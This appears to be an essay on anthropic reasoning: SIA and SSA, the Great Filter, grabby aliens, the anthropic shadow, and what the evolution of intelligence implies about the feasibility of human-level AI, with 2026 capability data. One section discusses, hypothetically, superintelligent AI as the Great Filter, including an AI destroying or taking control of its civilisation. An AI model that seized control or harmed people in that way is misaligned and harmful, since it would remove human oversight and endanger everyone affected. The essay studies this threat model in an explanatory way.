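One reply is that SIA already favours an infinite universe. Such a universe contains infinitely many civilisations at our stage whether the filter is early or late, so SIA no longer favours either without a rule for comparing infinities.

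Xu, in a reply based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, accepts SIA for the sake of argument. A civilisation that had spread across many galaxies could run computer simulations of far more people in our apparent situation than all the inhabited planets could support. If there were a trillion times as many, SIA would favour a universe in which civilisations expand and run simulations over Grace's universe by a trillion to one. Even if you thought such simulations had only a one in a million chance of being possible, the odds would still be a million to one. Under SIA, we would then probably be simulated, and there would be no strong reason to think that unsimulated civilisations do or don't face a late filter.

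Xu doesn't endorse SIA, and few people would find this conclusion easier to believe than Grace's. But the reply still undermines Grace's argument, because someone who gives the number of observers more weight than other evidence about the filter has no obvious reason not to reason the same way about simulations.

### Could AI be the filter?

A late filter has to stop almost every civilisation that reaches our stage. Bostrom pointed out that asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates, because some civilisations would escape by luck. The fall of an empire is too, since a delay of a few thousand years makes no difference on this timescale. He thought the most likely candidates were technologies that nearly all advanced civilisations discover and that nearly always destroy them. His list of possible catastrophes included superintelligent AI with destructive goals.

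An AI capable of destroying its makers could probably also spread through space. Lewis argues in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* that if this commonly happened, we should see such AIs or already have been wiped out by one. AI could therefore explain why there are no biological aliens, but not why we see no signs of activity in space.

So evidence for a late filter is evidence against AI as our main danger. In another version of the argument, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis adds that, conversely, anyone confident that AI is the main danger should think most of the filter is behind us. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, models what to believe when there is evidence for two dangers and at most one of them can be real. Evidence for each is then partly evidence against the other, so having evidence for both may be a reason for more optimism.

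Grace concluded in 2010 that, if you accept SIA, an AI able to travel between stars becomes a smaller concern relative to other threats. SIA raises the risk from anything that could be a late filter, but such an AI could not be one. The argument doesn't show that the risk from AI is small, and it is no stronger than the case for SIA.

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, defends the idea that AI is the Great Filter in a 2024 paper and in an article in The Conversation, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*. He suggests that superintelligent AI may arrive before a civilisation can establish itself on more than one planet, and that technical civilisations may therefore typically last less than 200 years.

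Such short lifetimes would explain why we hear no radio signals. To explain the absence of expansion as well, the AI would have to end or confine its civilisation and then not expand itself. Weapons run by AI might destroy the industry that the AI depended on, or an AI might take control and have no interest in other stars. Either could happen in a particular case, but something like this would have to happen almost every time, and nobody has given a good reason to expect that.

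Lewis's argument also has a gap. An AI that spread at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion, so hardly anyone would see it coming. Civilisations it had not yet reached would see an empty sky even if much of the universe was already occupied.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson and colleagues based a model of the universe on this selection effect. In the model, a "grabby" civilisation expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls and stops only where it meets another. No civilisation like ours can arise inside that space.

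The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long. In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing n steps within time t grows as tⁿ, so with six steps a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has up to a million times the chance of producing intelligent life. Most advanced life should therefore appear far in the future. With six steps, we would be among the earliest 11 per cent even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for trillions of years, we would be well within the earliest 1 per cent.

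If grabby civilisations are going to fill the universe fairly soon, civilisations like ours can only arise before they do, so our appearing when we did is no longer unusual.

The model has three parameters:

- **The number of hard steps.** With a habitable window of about 5.4 billion years, the 1.1 billion years that remain suggest about 4 steps, and the 0.4 billion before life appeared suggest about 12. Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
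- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.** They treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. In their view, this works even if humanity never becomes grabby, since our date still shows when a civilisation can reach the point where it might.
- **The speed of expansion.** Slow expansion would leave huge occupied regions visible in our sky, typically much larger than the full Moon. We see none, so they infer a speed of more than half that of light.

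With these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet a grabby civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The results make finding quieter aliens look unlikely. If each quiet civilisation lasts a million years, we could expect even one other to be active in our galaxy now only if quiet civilisations outnumbered grabby ones by more than ten million to one. At that ratio, if we are a typical quiet civilisation, our own chance of becoming grabby would be below one in ten million.

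All of this depends on the claim that we are early, which assumes that we are a random draw from all the advanced life there will ever be. That is SSA with a very wide reference class. Under SIA, our early date needs no explanation, because what matters is how many observers are in our position now, not how many civilisations might arise a trillion years from now. SIA also favours slow expansion, because it leaves more room for civilisations like ours. In an example from Olson and Ord that Xu quotes, someone who gives equal probability to maximum expansion speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light ends up 99.9 per cent sure of the lower one.

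Even under SSA, there may be a simpler explanation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that planets around small, long-lived stars are bad for complex life. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, whereas life on ocean worlds, for instance, might avoid most of the problems with those planets. That is possible, but we have no example of such life or of a grabby civilisation.

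The estimate of six steps is also doubtful, because it partly depends on treating the quick origin of life as a hard step. If life began easily, as Kipping's analysis suggests, its early date is not evidence about the number of hard steps, and the remaining evidence suggests about four. With four steps, we would still look early unless habitable planets are fairly short-lived, though not as early as with six. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* tests the deadline in a toy model and finds that it has a weak effect.

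### The anthropic shadow

Selection effects may also distort what we learn from Earth's history. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that we tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented our existence, because nobody is left to study the worst cases. They called this the anthropic shadow.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of striking a planet in some period and, if it strikes, a 90 per cent chance of leaving no observers. Out of 1,000 planets, it misses 500. Of the 500 it strikes, 450 lose their observers and 50 recover. Observers then exist on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or 9 per cent, have the catastrophe in their past. Observers who took that figure as the true risk of a strike would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

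In general, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ). Dividing P by this share gives the size of the underestimate:

(1 − PQ)/(1 − Q).

The factor is close to 1 for events that rarely kill everyone, and it grows without limit as Q approaches 1. We would therefore learn least from our past about the most lethal events.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas objects, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), that survival is itself evidence that the risk was low, and that this cancels the bias. Suppose Q is still 0.9 and a planet's record shows one catastrophe in eleven periods. The simple estimate of P is one in eleven, and correcting for the shadow raises it to one in two. Among planets that survive, such a record is about four times as likely if P is one in two as if it is one in eleven. But a planet has only a 0.14 per cent chance of surviving all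 eleven periods if P is one in two, compared with 39 per cent if P is one in eleven. Combining the two comparisons favours the lower estimate by about 70 to 1.

The cancellation is exact if we know Q. Each catastrophe in the record multiplies the record's probability by 1 − Q, whatever P is, so this factor drops out when we compare values of P. The historical frequency of catastrophes is then the right guide to P.

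Someone could reply that in a large enough universe a few planets survive even when the risk is high, and only their inhabitants can ask about it. The correction stays if you use SSA and compare yourself only with such survivors, but it disappears if you use SIA, because a lower risk leaves more survivors. Thomas's objection seems stronger than this reply to the extent that we know Earth in particular survived, since ignoring that would discard evidence. But Grace's argument also starts by counting our own existence as evidence, and there it makes our future look worse.

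For some dangers, we can avoid the dispute by using a record that doesn't depend on our survival. The Moon's craters are one such record, and they are informative about Earth because both bodies have been exposed to much the same asteroids and comets.

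## Does the evolution of intelligence show that human-level AI is feasible?

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence. Several writers have inferred that engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec was making this argument by 1976. He compared AI with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long. Human-level AI means systems that perform at least as well as humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest.

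Brains show that a physical system can be intelligent, and no selection effect casts doubt on that. But Moravec and Chalmers thought AI was achievable within this century, so they also needed evidence about how hard it is to find a design that works. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the fact that we evolved may be no evidence of this difficulty, just as finding life on Earth does not show whether life is common.

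### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the argument, which share these premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, it was not hard for evolution to do so.

The argument from problem difficulty has the further premise that a problem that was not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, so they will solve it before long by one method or another. The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on one specific method, programs that generate many candidate designs, test them and make altered copies of the best ones. If computers soon become fast enough to repeat the relevant part of our evolution this way, they should produce similar results, including human-level intelligence.

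Both versions fail without premise 2. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate why it matters with two extreme possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever does. In either case, intelligent beings would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet.

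Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar in the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* Bats have sonar, and we would exist even if they did not. If you initially thought it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers, finding it on Earth should make you favour the higher figure by 100 to 1. You can't draw the same conclusion about intelligence, because you could not have found yourself on a planet without it.

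### What the two anthropic rules imply

SIA, which favours hypotheses with more observers, restores support for premise 2 with almost no further argument. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life rather than on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so SIA favours the easy case by that factor. Even other evidence favouring the hard case by a trillion trillion to one would hardly affect the conclusion.

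SIA seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes billions of years but arises fairly reliably, over the easiest evolution imaginable. It favours hypotheses on which more observers see what we see, which is a planet where intelligence took 4.5 billion years to evolve and a sky with no other civilisations. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, fewer observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. If simulated people count as observers, SIA also supports the feasibility of AI more directly, because advanced AI would make it easier to run very large simulated populations.

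Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling an empirical question on nearly a priori grounds. The objection is strong. The SIA argument about evolution uses the same reasoning that leads to certainty that there are infinitely many observers, and someone who rejects that conclusion has little reason to trust the one about evolution.

SSA, which treats you as a random member of your reference class, gives no such help. If the class consists of evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so the fact that we evolved is not by itself evidence about how hard it was. To support premise 2 under SSA, we need facts that our existence did not guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom find two kinds: the intelligence of animals outside our line of descent, and when the steps within that line occurred.

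### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses evolved extensive central nervous systems, and they remember, communicate visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

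Octopuses evolved their intelligence independently of us, an example of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve a similar trait. Because we could have existed without clever octopuses, their existence is evidence that evolving their level of intelligence from a simple nervous system is not extraordinarily hard.

Convergent evolution gives premise 2 moderate support. Suppose four views start out equally likely: that there was no great luck after the first nervous systems appeared, that the luck lay in the design of those nervous systems, that it came between worms and crows, or that it came between crows and humans. Convergence nearly rules out the third view. The other three predict clever animals about equally well, so the probability of no great luck rises only from 25 to 33 per cent.

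The octopus, the crow and the elephant all inherited neurons from the ancestor they share with us. Nervous systems appear to have evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have passed on some less visible advantage. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the lineages' common ancestor already had. Lineages could also share more recent luck. If the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs cleared the way for both clever birds and clever mammals, the intelligence of crows and elephants did not evolve independently of ours in the way the argument requires, though octopuses would be less affected.

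These animals may also have the wrong kind of intelligence. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but programmers can't easily extend its methods to other tasks. A crow's brain may similarly rely on methods that work well for a crow but could never develop into human-level intelligence.

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, but this is only weak evidence that the last stage of its evolution was hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction, no other hominin survives, and we now occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be the only one on their planet even where intelligence evolves easily.

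### How many hard steps could be recent?

The dates of evolutionary steps provide evidence about the part of the path that convergence doesn't cover. On planets that complete all their hard steps, the steps happen at roughly random times, so two of them are unlikely to happen very close together.

Suppose human intelligence was the last of four hard steps. The other three then fall at random in the previous 4.5 billion years. The human and chimpanzee lines split about 6 million years ago, so the chance that another hard step fell after the split is

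1 − (1 − 6/4,500)³ ≈ 0.4 per cent.

The chance is higher over longer periods or with more hard steps in total:

| Period before the present | Chance of a second hard step, if 4 in total | If 7 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Since the split from chimpanzees (6 million years) | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Since early primates (85 million years) | 6% | 11% |
| Since the ancestor shared with octopuses (560 million years) | 33% | 55% |

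If the hard-steps model is right, Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that at most one hard step has occurred since the split from chimpanzees is therefore well supported. The timing rules out very little for the longer period since the first nervous systems, and there the case for few hard steps depends on evidence from animals.

Even one recent hard step could be a serious obstacle, since we cannot tell from the dates how hard it was. Language, one of the two steps that Prokopenko and colleagues singled out, would be an example.

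The evolution of intelligence could also have required luck that its timing wouldn't reveal. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can't develop into human-level intelligence, and the first form to appear takes over the niches that a better one would need. Most planets would then never evolve human-level intelligence. The few that happened to start with a suitable form would have an ordinary evolutionary history, and their inhabitants would see no sign of their luck.

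### Replaying evolution on a computer

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on premise 2 and also on how much computation it would take to repeat the relevant part of evolution. Engineers can skip the chemistry of cells, because computers already have a power supply, so Shulman and Bostrom count only the computation needed for nervous systems.

They estimate that there are 10¹⁹ insects and generously give each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴. Allowing ten times as much for all other animals gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Simple models of a neuron need about 1,000 FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. More abstract models could reduce this to about 1, and very detailed ones could raise it to about 10¹⁰. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life:

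- lowest estimate: 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOPS
- highest estimate: 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOPS.

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. Subtracting the saving from abstract neuron models twice would produce this error. The fastest computer of the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would bring the fastest machine to about 10³¹ FLOPS, which matches the published minimum but is a thousand times short of the corrected one, 10³⁴.

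A computer running at 10³⁴ FLOPS for a year would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. This is close to a figure that the researcher Ajeya Cotra used in an influential 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her framework, as Epoch AI summarises it, treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. She used six biological comparisons to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need with 2020 methods. The most demanding, the evolution anchor, covers all the neural computation from the first animals with neurons to modern humans, which is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave it about a tenth of the weight in her forecast and expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement to about 10³⁶ FLOP by 2100.

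Later work has changed the number very little. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentoring project, derive upper bounds from the energy the Sun supplies. Converting that energy into computation at the efficiency of the human brain gives 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and using the efficiency of the whole body gives 2 × 10⁴⁰. They first hoped to estimate the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which the anchor omits, but made little progress. Evolution took place in the physical world, so it needed no simulated environment. Simulating that world down to the particles would take an infeasible amount of computation, though Shulman and Bostrom doubt that it would be necessary.

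People often treat the evolution anchor as an upper limit on the computation AI could require, and selection effects matter most for this use. Cotra's figure estimates the computation in one run of evolution. If only one run in a million leads from the first neurons to human-level intelligence, we should expect to need about a million runs, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Engineers could reduce this total by saving their progress. If there were two lucky steps, each with a one in a thousand chance, they could repeat each stage separately and need a few thousand partial runs rather than a million complete ones. But a single step with a one in 10²⁴ chance would still be infeasible. The anchor is an upper limit only if premise 2 holds, and under SSA we don't know that it does.

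### From evolution to engineering

An engineer could search for intelligence less wastefully than evolution did. Natural selection favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, such as a slow childhood and a brain that uses a lot of energy, and much of selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer can select for intelligence directly, set gradually harder tests and abandon a design that has stopped improving. Shulman and Bostrom think this could shrink the search by many orders of magnitude, but they can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25.

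Shulman adds that some things that are hard for evolution are fairly easy for us, including supersonic flight and nuclear fission. But the reverse may also happen. Evolution has produced countless kinds of fly, while engineers have yet to build a machine that can feed, heal and copy itself using what it finds in a rubbish bin. To get from "not hard for evolution" to "not extremely difficult for engineers", we need some independent reason to trust engineers with this particular problem. Shulman and Bostrom saw that this is awkward for the argument, because someone with enough confidence in AI researchers wouldn't need the evidence from evolution.

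In 2012 there was little direct evidence about how far engineers would get, but now there is a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 15 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its results. A commenter on the post points out that the most capable models may have used more, but even a hundred times as much would leave a gap of 13 orders of magnitude.

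Claude models can also do some skilled work from start to finish. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 met it on 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Some of the gain came from better supporting software and larger budgets rather than better models.

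This is not yet human-level AI in the sense defined above. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One of the six was Fable 5.2, a later version of Fable 5. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and its twin, Mythos 5.2, solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that progress in the skills needed for AI research remains fast and is becoming harder to measure.

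Language models learn from text that humans wrote, and the 10²⁶ FLOP do not include the evolution of the brains that wrote it. The gap of 15 orders of magnitude therefore does not show that evolution wasted nearly all its computation. The anchor may still be a fair estimate of the computation needed to find intelligence from scratch, but it was a poor guide to how much AI would need because engineers did not start from scratch.

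For the same reason, success in AI would be weak evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily on other planets. If language was the one hard step in our recent past, a model trained on text bypasses that step. Engineers could then build human-level AI easily even if human-level intelligence almost never evolves.

The evolutionary argument therefore shows much less than Moravec and Chalmers took it to show. The abilities of current models, and how quickly they are improving, are now better evidence about whether human-level AI is feasible than the history of life is. The argument still has some force against the view that machines must always fall short in some particular ability, since human brains are physical systems that have all the abilities in question. But if current methods stall, we can't tell from our evolution how long it would take to find better ones.
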